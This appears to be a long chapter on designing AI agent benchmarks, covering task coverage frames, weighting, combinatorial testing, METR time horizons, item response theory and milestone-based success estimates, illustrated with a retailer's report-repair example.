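Without a list, the tasks tend to reflect whoever supplied them. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 138 tasks that 20 AI researchers, AI practitioners and software developers collected from real work. The tasks test six capabilities, four of which are kinds of programming: games, front ends, back ends and general code. This mix probably reflects the contributors' own work. Xu and colleagues point out that the source of a benchmark's tasks determines how people build them, not which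 work they cover.

### Listing the cells

The retailer's tree has five subgoals, and the evaluator can supply, hide, contradict or remove the information for each one. These four conditions give 5 × 4 = 20 combinations, or cells. Suppose the evaluator already has 30 tasks. The agent attempts a whole repair in each, but the evaluator designed each task to test one subgoal under one condition.

| Subgoal | Supplied | Must be found | Contradicted | Absent |
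|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Establish what the report should contain | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Find the fault | 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Repair it | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Check the figures against the source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Hand over | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The suite covers 8 of the 20 cells, or 40%, and another task about a hidden fault would not raise that figure. The empty fourth row is the most worrying part of the table. In all 30 systems the totals are right as soon as the job has run, so an agent that never checks them is not marked down.

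The evaluator also needs to cover the types of plan in the tree, which are sequence, selection, parallel and any order. These describe how subgoals fit together, so it makes more sense to list them separately than to multiply the 20 cells by four. The 30 tasks cover two of the four types, sequence and any order. They don't cover selection because the totals always match, so the agent never has to choose between handing over and going back to look for another fault. They don't cover parallel work because the tills send no new sales during the repair.

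Ergonomists choose test scenarios for nuclear control rooms in much the same way. In *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems*, O'Hara and Wachtel recommend sampling from plant conditions, the operators' tasks, and circumstances known to cause trouble, such as fatigue or a hard-to-notice second fault. Their scenarios also include several failures at once, even where the plant's designers planned for only one at a time.

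A coverage figure depends heavily on how finely the evaluator divides the work. Dividing subgoals 2 and 4 into their three parts each gives the frame nine rows and 36 cells. Suppose the existing tasks about finding the fault test whether the agent can identify the failed stage and its cause, but not which other nights were affected. The same 30 tasks then cover 10 of 36 cells, or 28%. Removing empty cells raises the figure, and removing all of them brings it to 100%. An evaluator may have good reason to drop a situation that the staff consider impossible, but should therefore publish the list of dropped cells.

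### Weighting the cells

The 20 cells don't matter equally. The evaluator can give each cell a weight $w$, the frequency of the situation multiplied by the consequence of failing in it. Coverage is then the weight of the cells that the suite touches, divided by the weight of all cells:

$$C_w = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{touched}} w_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{all}} w_i}$$

For the consequences, the evaluator can reuse the severity scores from the task analysis, which were 8, 5, 4, 10 and 2 for the five subgoals. The weights shouldn't include the agent's failure rate, because coverage is meant to describe the work and shouldn't change when someone tests a new model.

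Suppose the retailer's records of past repairs show that staff were given the information they needed in 40% of cases, had to find it in 45%, and had conflicting sources in 5%. In the other 10%, nobody had the information. To keep the arithmetic simple, the next table uses these rates for every subgoal. It also shows the effect of adding two tasks about checking the figures, one where the request names the trustworthy source and one where the agent has to find it.

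| Weighting | 30 tasks | 32 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% |
| Frequency only | 68% | 85% |
| Consequence only | 33% | 50% |
| Frequency × consequence | 56% | 85% |

The same 30 tasks can therefore cover a third or two-thirds of the work. The combined weights also show which task to write next. A task in which the agent must find a source and check figures against it would add 15.5 percentage points to the coverage, while one with contradictory information about what the report should contain would add 1.4.

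Choosing tasks by weight alone would be a mistake, though. After the two additions, ten cells are still empty. They cover all the cases of contradictory or absent information, and make up half the frame but only 15% of its weight. These cases are rare at this retailer because the staff know their system. But the claim is about agents in systems they have never seen, where an out-of-date note could easily be more common and more misleading. A sensible compromise is to write at least one task for every possible cell and use the weights to decide where to add more.

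Designers of medical exams have to make the same choice. O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues (2019), in *Validating the Test Plan Specifications*, compared seven ways of weighting topics in the certification exam for US family doctors. Cardiovascular conditions would fill 17.6% of the exam if topics were weighted only by frequency, and 8.5% if they were weighted only by the importance of treating them correctly. The same change would raise the share for neurological conditions from 4.5% to 8.9%. They conclude that data can show whether a weighting is reasonable, but that choosing one is a policy decision. An evaluator should at least publish the unweighted figure and the weights, so that readers who disagree with the weighting can calculate their own figure.

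### Why not draw the tasks at random?

If the evaluator draws tasks at random from the frame, the average score is an unbiased estimate of the average across the whole frame. But test suites are usually small, and a small random sample can represent the work poorly. Lammlein, Peterson and Rosse (1988), in *Test of a Probabilistic Sampling Critical Task Selection Model for Performance Testing*, tried random draws for US Navy radio operators. Experts weighted 124 job tasks, and a computer drew sets of 15 from them, about the most that a hands-on test can usually include. Chance considerably affected which tasks ended up in the sets, and the experts rejected the sets as a poor reflection of the job.

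At the retailer, drawing 30 tasks at random from 20 equally likely cells would leave about four cells empty on average, since $20 \times 0.95^{30} \approx 4.3$. An evaluator who chooses deliberately can fill all 20 cells with 20 tasks. Random selection is still useful within a cell, where a program can pick the stores, dates and cause of the fault so that the evaluator doesn't keep returning to the same favourite examples.

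### What current benchmarks cover

The largest study of coverage so far is *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, published in March 2026. It brings together 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and compares them with the occupations in O\*NET. The researchers used O\*NET to build one taxonomy of work domains, with 23 job families at the top, and another of skills, with 41 work activities such as "getting information". A language model then read each task and named every branch it belonged to. The study defines coverage as

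$$c(\mathcal{E}, T) = \frac{|\varphi(\mathcal{E})|}{|\mathcal{P}(T)|}$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of tasks, $\varphi(\mathcal{E})$ the different branches of the taxonomy they map to, and $\mathcal{P}(T)$ all the branches of the taxonomy $T$. This is the same calculation as the unweighted 40% for the retailer.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks mapped | Domains covered | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
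| GDPval | 220 | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| TheAgentCompany | 175 | 175 | 30.4% | 56.1% |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 300 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| All 43 benchmarks | 72,342 | 10,288 | 56.5% | 85.4% |

To save money, the researchers mapped only a sample of tasks from the larger benchmarks, adding them in batches of five until new batches contributed very little. GDPval has a tenth as many tasks as SWE-bench but covers more than three times as many domains and skills. SWE-bench's narrow coverage is reasonable for a test of programming, but it becomes a problem when somebody cites a score as evidence about work in general. TheAgentCompany, which simulates the internal services of a business, covers nearly as many skills as GDPval but fewer domains.

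The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, which account for only 7.6% of US employment. Management makes up 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, even though the study classes 88% and 70% of the work in these fields as digital. The benchmarks mainly test skills in getting information and working with computers, and include little that involves dealing with other people. The researchers suspect this is because developers prefer work that is easy to describe in an instruction and easy to check.

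The overall figure of 56.5% is less reassuring than it sounds. It corresponds to 13 of the 23 job families, and the figure for skills corresponds to 35 of the 41 activities. If the researchers counted at that level, one accounting task is enough to cover all of business and finance. Legal work counts as covered with about 58 of the 19,179 examples in the comparison. Coverage of the taxonomy's 743 occupations that involve computers would presumably be much lower.

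The study checked the model's labels on 90 examples, where two human annotators and the model agreed on 90.9% of the domain labels and 89.3% of the skill labels. An appendix describes a different check, with 20 examples from each benchmark, in which the model matched human judgement 92% and 93% of the time. Either result is good enough for comparing large domains, but coverage is more sensitive to errors because a single task can make a category count as covered. Suppose no benchmark contains work from some job family, but the model wrongly assigns one task in a thousand to it. About ten of the 10,288 tasks would then carry the label, and the family would count as covered. Requiring several tasks that a person has checked before counting a family as covered would prevent most of these errors.

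Measured coverage depends on how the benchmarks are labelled. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) assigned 452 public benchmarks by hand to the same 41 O\*NET activities and found that they covered 24 of them, or 59%. That is fewer activities than the 43 agent benchmarks covered, despite there being about ten times as many benchmarks. The results differ partly because the 43 agent benchmarks include simulations of physical and social tasks. But Hudson also labelled whole benchmarks, while the model labelled individual tasks and could count an activity as covered if a single task matched it.

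### Labels that overstate what a test covers

One of Hudson's 24 covered activities is "assisting and caring for others". The 21 benchmarks under this heading include HealthBench, which is about health, but also a French version of MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects) and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A model doesn't have to assist or care for anyone to do well on the last two.

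The retailer's frame has the same weakness. The evaluator could fill the cell for checking figures against a source the agent must find, but the task would test very little if the correct total were in a file called "correct_total". Before counting a cell as filled, the evaluator should therefore confirm that an agent can't pass the task without doing the work the cell describes. One way is to run the task with an agent told to skip that subgoal. If the agent still passes, the cell should be counted as empty.

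Even a well-designed task covers a cell only if the cell's situation comes up during the trial. Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) measured this in *Skill Coverage* for agent skills, which are documents that tell an agent how to do a kind of work, such as editing spreadsheets. They turned the documents into rules of the form "when this happens, the agent shall do that". A rule counted as covered if its condition arose in the transcript, whether or not the agent obeyed it. On average, five combinations of agent and model covered only 39% to 46% of the rules for the tasks in SkillsBench. For example, a task that involves reading text from a PDF may not trigger the other rules for PDFs.

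Another language model decided which rules each transcript covered, and it agreed with people in 89% of the sampled cases, so the percentages are approximate. It is still useful to measure coverage separately from success in this way. An agent at the retailer that delivers wrong figures without checking them has covered subgoal 4 and failed it. An agent that never finds the fault doesn't reach subgoal 4, so its trial provides no evidence about checking. Coverage therefore depends on the agent, and weak agents will leave more of the later cells untested. The evaluator can test those cells by starting some trials with the earlier work already done.

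Tasks can also repeat one pattern under different names. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, object to one set of evaluations partly on the ground that they are less independent than their number suggests. The effect on a score can be large. Suppose 30 tasks consist of three patterns with ten versions each, and results within a pattern have a correlation of 0.5. By a standard formula from survey statistics, the suite carries about as much information as

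$$\frac{30}{1 + (10 - 1) \times 0.5} \approx 5.5$$

independent tasks. Counting cells instead of tasks helps to reveal this, as long as the evaluator doesn't spread one pattern over several cells by changing the wording.

### Covering combinations

An agent may handle two difficulties separately but fail when they occur together. Suppose that £10,000 of a £14,600 difference comes from refunds and the other £4,600 from sales missing from the report. An agent that has passed one task about refunds and another about missing sales might still attribute the whole difference to refunds. The tasks covered both cells, but neither tested whether the agent could separate the two causes.

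Software testers know well that some faults appear only when conditions combine. Kuhn's slides, *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (2012), describe a medical device that failed only when its altitude setting was zero and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute. Testing each setting by itself could easily miss the fault. O'Hara and Wachtel make a similar point about control rooms, where parts that work in isolation may not work together.

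In the retailer's frame, four tasks can cover every cell but only 25% of the pairs of conditions. A whole repair passes through all five subgoals, so a task that sets an information condition for each subgoal covers five cells. Four tasks can therefore cover all 20 cells: one with everything supplied, one with everything hidden, one with everything contradicted and one with everything absent. But there are ten ways to choose two subgoals and 16 ways to combine their conditions, which makes 160 pairs. Each task covers ten pairs, so these four cover 40.

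Covering every combination would take $4^5 = 1{,}024$ tasks. Covering every pair takes only 16, if the evaluator arranges the conditions so that no pair occurs twice. Some combinations will be impossible, and the evaluator can leave these out. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives a small example in which 9 of the 34 valid test cases together cover every valid pair.

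An evaluator can also measure how well an existing suite covers pairs of settings, using methods described in a report by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2012), published by NIST, the US standards institute. One example in the report is a set of spacecraft tests that was not designed to cover pairs. For 82% of the pairs of settings, the tests included every combination of values. The retailer's 30 tasks would probably do much worse, because each makes only one thing difficult.

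Some agent benchmarks now combine requirements in the same task on purpose. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) has 555 tasks in customer-management systems, each labeled with one or more of 36 capabilities. One task may require the agent to update a record, do so in the right order, explain the change to a customer and leave a protected record alone.

It isn't clear how far the argument from software applies to agents. A program with a fault triggered by two settings together fails whenever both are present, while an agent may fail in one trial and succeed in the next. Combined tasks are also harder to interpret, because a failure may come from either difficulty or from the combination. The evaluator therefore needs tasks that present each difficulty alone as well as tasks that combine them. If an agent passes 90% of trials with late refunds and 90% with missing sales, but only 40% with both, the combination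 is probably causing failures, since the agent would pass about 81% if the two difficulties were independent.

### Occupational taxonomies and task analysis

O\*NET and a task analysis can both supply a frame, but they describe work on very different scales. O\*NET includes 1,016 occupations and is ready to use, and independent researchers can apply it to the same benchmarks and compare their results. A task analysis of the retailer's nightly report covers one job in one company, so it can't show that agent benchmarks neglect legal work.

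On the other hand, O\*NET would reveal almost nothing about the retailer's 30 tasks. Nearly all of them would fall under activities such as "working with computers" and "analyzing data or information", and so would the two missing tasks about checking the figures. O\*NET also has finer levels of activity, but *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) rejects them as too detailed for people to label benchmarks consistently. It starts from O\*NET's 18,796 task statements, keeps the 12,611 from occupations that need at least medium preparation, and groups them into 18 categories. These categories make labelling easier, but they are even less specific about the decisions an agent has to make.

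A task analysis has that detail but takes far longer. Dominguez and colleagues allow a month for a full goal-directed task analysis (GDTA). At that rate, one team would need about 62 years to analyse all 743 occupations that involve computers. The analyses would also have gaps, because experts leave out steps in interviews, so a suite could cover every cell of the resulting frame and still miss part of the job.

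The two approaches work better together. An evaluator can use O\*NET to choose jobs from different families and a task analysis to choose tasks within each job. Covering one job from each of the 23 families would take a team about two years. The resulting benchmark could support fairly detailed claims about those 23 jobs, but only tentative ones about the other 720.

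## Setting and checking difficulty

A suite can cover every cell of its frame and still be poor at comparing agents. If two agents both pass 98% of the retailer's tasks, or both pass 2%, the evaluator can't tell from the scores which one to trust with the nightly report. The evaluator needs tasks at several levels of difficulty, and evidence that the higher levels are harder for agents.

An evaluator can predict how difficult a task will be for agents by timing people on it, or by analyzing which parts of its structure make it hard. The evaluator can check either prediction only by running agents on the task.

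### Timing people

The best-known measure based on human time is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first has people with relevant expertise attempt each task, usually about four times in total, and takes the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took. Suppose three engineers restore the sales report in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, and a fourth gives up after three hours. METR would leave out the fourth attempt, so the geometric mean is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, which is 60 minutes.

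Each agent then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes people $t$ minutes, $\alpha$ reflects the agent's ability, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Both sides of the equation are zero when the chance of success is 50%, so the 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes. An agent with $\alpha = 6$ and $\beta = 1$ has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. Both horizons refer to the time people take to do the tasks, and METR's calculation ignores the time the agent takes.

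Because two parameters fix the whole curve, the horizons for different success rates depend on one another. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) points out that an agent can lower its 80% horizon by getting better at tasks it passes only 20% of the time. Better results on these long tasks flatten the curve, which then predicts more failures on short tasks.

When a test puts an agent in an unfamiliar environment, it makes more sense to time qualified people who have never seen the system than people who already know it. The retailer's own administrator might restore the report in 15 minutes, while an equally skilled stranger needs two hours to learn how the system works. An evaluator who times the administrator will label the task as short, even though the agent is in the stranger's position. It also makes sense to give the people being timed the same instructions as the agent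 and to score their work with the same grader.

### METR's November 2026 update

By mid-2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise.

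The November update (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) therefore added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* had put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or about 4.3 months.

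Models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. METR describes newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, and models from a year ago as "clearly below the bar". In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

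A likely reason is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer immediately. Newsroom America contrasts coding and mathematics with choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define and slow to confirm. The retailer has both kinds of work. An agent can find out within minutes whether the report's totals match the tills, but if it advises the finance director on which of last year's stock orders to reconsider, nobody may know for months whether the advice was good. Both jobs might take a person a day, so an evaluator who labels tasks only by human time would rate them equally difficult. The label should also record how soon the agent can learn that it is wrong.

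Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks horizons from benchmarks greatly overstate what models do at work. At 80% success, benchmark-based estimates for the same models are 33 times the horizon OpenAI reports for work inside the company and 41 times Google's. Those estimates were converted from an index of many benchmarks to METR's scale, and the conversion may explain some of the gap. But OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite, so at least part of the gap is probably real. The retailer shouldn't assume that an agent with a one-week horizon can work unsupervised for a week.

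### How far to trust the times

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's earlier data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time a task's length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible curve, the same for every AI, and found that difficulty hardly rose with length between 2 and 30 minutes. A rise in an AI's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

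To check that they weren't just fitting noise, they repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on the families left out. The flexible curve beat the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest AIs, the two methods give nearly the same results, so the choice between them has little effect on estimates of recent horizons.

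It matters more to someone building a suite. Suppose the retailer's tasks take people between 5 minutes and 3 hours. An evaluator might call the 5-minute tasks easy and the 25-minute tasks medium, but METR's data suggest that agents could find them about equally hard. For data repairs, the flat stretch may lie elsewhere or not exist. The evaluator can only find out by plotting agents' results against the times people take. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the curve could flatten or steepen again beyond about 30 hours, where their data end. METR's newest tasks are useful mostly because they take longer than that.

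The human times also contain errors. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Measurements were less common for long tasks, with only 5 for the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates how much such errors affect the horizons. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because the times of people who finished a task understate its difficulty when others failed it.

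The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. That makes sense because an error that scales all the human times equally also scales every model's horizon equally, so it does not change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test for one error that would change it, which is that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the times for those tasks are too short, and recent models' horizons are too low compared with older ones.

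The choice of tasks matters at least as much. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. Changing the evaluation software also reduced GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on the larger suite was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) notes that the first suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most at the time, so one or two more successes could raise a model's horizon significantly.

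As models approach the top of a suite, choices in the analysis also matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting method. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable statistical models that matched the data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

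Human completion time can separate a one-hour task from a ten-hour one, at least in software, but it is a poor guide to small differences. It may not work at all in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian mention that METR itself found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks.

### Predicting difficulty from structure

The time a task takes also doesn't show what makes it hard. An hour of copying figures and an hour of working out which of two notes is wrong count the same on METR's scale. A task analysis records the difference, so it may be possible to predict difficulty directly from the analysis.

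Robert Wood, who studied work performance, proposed a way to do this in *Task complexity* (1986). Wood divides complexity into three kinds. Component complexity depends on how many distinct acts a task requires and how many pieces of information, or cues, each act uses. If act $i$ uses $W_i$ cues, a task of $n$ acts has component complexity

$$TC_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i.$$

Coordinative complexity depends on how the acts relate to one another, including which must come before others. Dynamic complexity depends on how much those requirements change during the task.

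The retailer's subgoal 4, checking the figures, has three parts. Finding a trustworthy source uses two cues (where each table gets its data and when the fault began), comparing it with the report uses two sets of totals, and explaining the differences uses three cues (refunds, late tills and closed stores). These add up to a component complexity of 7. The parts must be done in order, which adds coordinative complexity. If the tills keep sending sales during the check, the correct total keeps changing, which adds dynamic complexity.

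An evaluator can calculate these numbers before building anything, but every cue counts equally in them. An out-of-date note about refunds adds one cue, which raises component complexity from 7 to 8. An obvious column label would raise it by the same amount, though the note is far more likely to cause a failure.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* also measures complexity from the work itself. It counts steps to put tasks from different benchmarks on one scale, and defines an agent's autonomy as its performance frontier across tasks of increasing complexity. Suppose an agent at the retailer passes 90% of repairs that take 6 steps, 70% of those that take 12 and 40% of those that take 24. If the retailer requires a 50% pass rate, the agent's frontier is somewhere between 12 and 24 steps.

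Counting steps, unlike measuring human time, doesn't require hiring anybody to attempt the task. But the count depends on what the analyst calls a step. In the comparison of people and agents described earlier, people took nearly 30 times as many actions as agents on the same tasks. Counting the subgoals in a task analysis avoids that problem, provided the evaluator divides every task by the same rule. Otherwise a task could be rated harder just because an analyst had more time to write it up.

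In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate what a task demands instead of counting its parts. They wrote rubrics for 18 scales, including how hard it is to pick out the relevant information, and had a language model rate thousands of test questions on each. An AI's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A time horizon is defined the same way, with task length in place of demand. The ratings helped predict whether an AI would answer a given question correctly, even on benchmarks not used in the fitting.

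This is promising for the retailer, because the scales could show that an agent fails because it selects information poorly, not because it lacks database knowledge. However, a rater can judge the fixed demands of a test question by reading it, while the demands of a repair depend on the agent's route. For example, an agent that goes straight to the till records never has to judge the misleading note. The evaluator would therefore have to rate the environment as well as the request, and check the transcripts to confirm that the agent faced those demands.

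Ergonomists have their own numbers for what makes people fail. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which J. C. Williams introduced in the 1980s, starts from a basic error probability $P_0$ for a type of task and multiplies it for each condition that makes errors more likely:

$$P = P_0 \prod_i \left[(m_i - 1)a_i + 1\right]$$

Here $m_i$ is the largest factor by which condition $i$ can multiply the error probability, and $a_i$, between 0 and 1, is the analyst's judgement of how fully the condition applies. Restoring a system by following procedures, with some checking, has a $P_0$ of 0.003. Unfamiliarity can multiply this by up to 17 and poor feedback by up to 4. If the analyst sets $a_i$ to 0.5 for unfamiliarity and 0.4 for poor feedback, the multipliers are 9 and 2.2, and the error probability rises to about 6%.

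Williams based these multipliers on research about human performance, so they can't be assumed to hold for agents. People find a situation unfamiliar when they haven't trained for it, but a model's training data may include thousands of descriptions of a fault that no engineer at the retailer has ever seen. HEART also has multipliers for disrupted sleep and low morale, which don't apply to agents, and none for a conversation so long that the agent loses track of its early results. HEART's list of conditions can still suggest what to vary, but the size of each effect has to be measured in trials with agents.

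The formula can also produce values above 1, which can't be probabilities. For restoring a system in one attempt without procedures, $P_0$ is 0.26. The same two conditions would raise it to 5.1, so the analyst has to cap it at 1.

### A model that trials can correct

Item response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations, avoids this problem. It gives each agent an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $b$ on the same scale, and predicts

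$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

When ability equals difficulty, the agent succeeds half the time. In an explanatory version of the model, the evaluator builds $b$ from the task's features:

$$b = b_0 + \sum_k w_k x_k$$

Here $b_0$ is the difficulty of a basic task, $x_k$ is 1 if the task has feature $k$ and 0 if not, and $w_k$ is how much the feature adds to the difficulty. Each feature present multiplies the odds of failure, so the probability never goes above 1. The scale has no natural zero, so only differences on it are meaningful.

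Suppose the basic repair has a difficulty of −1.0. A source that contradicts another adds 0.8. Delayed feedback, such as a job that the agent can't run before 2 a.m., adds 0.6. A new rule, such as reruns counting the day's sales a second time, adds 1.1. The table shows what these illustrative weights predict for two agents.

| Version of the repair | $b$ | Agent with $\theta = 1$ | Agent with $\theta = 2$ |
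|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | −1.0 | 88% | 95% |
| Contradictory source | −0.2 | 77% | 90% |
| Contradictory source and delayed feedback | 0.4 | 65% | 83% |
| All three features | 1.5 | 38% | 62% |

The two agents differ by only 7 points on the basic repair but by 24 on the hardest version. Once evaluators have reliable weights, they can therefore choose features that bring the tasks' difficulty close to the abilities of the agents they want to compare.

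To estimate the weights, the evaluator runs matched versions of the same repair with and without each feature. Suppose an agent passes 88 of 100 trials of the basic version and 71 of 100 with the new rule. The weight is the difference in log odds:

$$\log\frac{88}{12} - \log\frac{71}{29} \approx 1.99 - 0.90 = 1.10$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.8. So 200 trials show that the new rule (1.1) makes the repair harder, but even that many can't show that it adds more difficulty than the contradictory source (0.8).

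Running the same two tasks another thousand times would narrow the interval but still test only one new rule. Repeated trials also tend to agree. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an AI's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, while independent attempts would have agreed in about 60%. An evaluator therefore learns more by testing more systems than by repeating trials.

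For example, the three features give eight combinations. If the evaluator builds all eight in each of five invented systems, there will be 40 tasks. Running six agents five times on each task would produce 1,200 trials, from which a standard statistics program can estimate the base difficulty, the three weights and the six abilities together. The fit should include a random term for each task and for each system, because two tasks with the same features won't be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian fit a model like this, with human time as the explanatory feature and random terms for tasks and task families.

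The standard deviation of the random term measures how much task difficulty varies for reasons the features don't capture. If it were 1, about two-thirds of the tasks with all three features would have pass rates between 18% and 62% for the agent with $\theta = 1$. Without the random term, they would all have a pass rate of 38%. With that much variation, the label "contradictory, delayed, new rule" would help predict the average pass rate over many tasks but would be of little use for predicting the pass rate on any one of them.

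There are several ways the model could turn out to be wrong, and the trials can test them:

- The features may not predict anything in a new system. The evaluator can fit the weights on four systems, predict the results on the fifth, and repeat this until each system has had its turn. If human time alone predicts the fifth system better, the features aren't worth the trouble.
- Two features may interact. The weights for a contradictory source and delayed feedback predict that 65% of trials with both will succeed. If only 40% do, the model needs an extra term for the pair.
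- A feature may be hard for one agent and harmless for another. An agent that always tests a rerun on a copy of the table won't notice the new rule about reruns. A single weight would be an average of two quite different agents.
- The weights may go out of date. Developers could train the next model on just this kind of contradiction, after which the 0.8 might fall to 0.2.

The 40 matched tasks show the effect of contradictory sources more clearly than ratings of an existing benchmark would, because the evaluator has added the contradiction to a repair that is otherwise the same. In an ordinary benchmark, tasks with contradictory sources may also be longer and involve more tables, so it is hard to tell which of these causes the failures.

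The evaluator can estimate the features' weights only if the agents sometimes fail. If an agent passes all eight versions, the features are easy for it, but its results don't show which features are harder than others. If the strongest agents pass every version, the evaluator can estimate the weights from weaker agents, but those weights may not apply to the strongest ones, which people most want to know about.

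### Multiplying the subgoals

An evaluator can also use a task analysis to predict the success rate of complete runs by multiplying the success rates of the subgoals. In the retailer's example, this gave about 34%.

The method would be most useful when complete successes are rare. An agent that passes each of five subgoals 20% of the time would complete all five about once in 3,000 attempts. Measuring that rate directly would take many thousands of complete trials, but a few hundred trials of the separate subgoals would be enough to estimate it.

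Researchers at Google DeepMind used this idea in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues, 2024). Their milestone method divides a task into stages, estimates the agent's chance of completing each stage once the earlier ones are done, and multiplies these probabilities to estimate its chance of completing the whole task. The models of the time failed most of the complete tasks, so a plain pass rate would often have been zero.

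Højmark and colleagues (2024) tested the method in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. Its estimates varied less than those from counting complete successes, but they were too low on many realistic tasks. A second method from the Google DeepMind paper, which used human guidance to estimate what the agent could do alone, underestimated even more.

The retailer's plan shows how an underestimate can arise, because it lets the agent retry from subgoal 2. The chance of completing subgoals 2 to 4 in one pass is $0.70 \times 0.90 \times 0.60 = 0.378$. If the agent notices every failure and makes one independent second pass through all three, the chance rises to $1 - 0.622^2$, or about 0.61. Subgoals 1 and 5 each have a 0.95 chance of being completed, so the chance of completing the whole task is about 55%.

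The result depends heavily on what the agent notices and how much it repeats.

| What happens after a failure in subgoals 2 to 4 | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| The agent never tries again | 34% |
| It notices failures in 2 and 3 only, and repeats 2 to 4 once | 47% |
| It notices every failure, and repeats 2 to 4 once | 55% |
| It notices each failure at once, and repeats only that subgoal | 68% |

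The second row is probably the most realistic. An agent that fails to find or repair the fault will likely notice, because it still has no working report. But an agent that skips the check in subgoal 4 or accepts wrong figures has no reason to go back.

Second attempts may not be independent either. An old note that misled the agent the first time is still there the second time. If the second pass through subgoals 2 to 4 is only half as likely to succeed as the first, even an agent that notices every failure would complete the task about 45% of the time instead of 55%.

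Multiplication can also give too high an estimate, because a milestone trial starts from a clean state with the earlier work done correctly, while in a complete trial the agent continues from the state its own earlier work has produced. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which earlier errors raised the error rate on later steps for models that didn't reason before answering. Qwen3 in its thinking mode stayed fairly accurate up to the hundredth turn. Current agents may therefore be less affected by their earlier errors, and the evaluator can check by starting some trials of subgoal 4 from states the agent produced.

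Telling an agent to check its work again doesn't always help. *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that models that reconsider an answer can spoil a correct one. Suppose an agent gets the right totals in 60% of trials, and a review corrects half of its wrong totals but spoils a tenth of the right ones. The review raises the pass rate to 74%, but counting only the corrections would give 80%.

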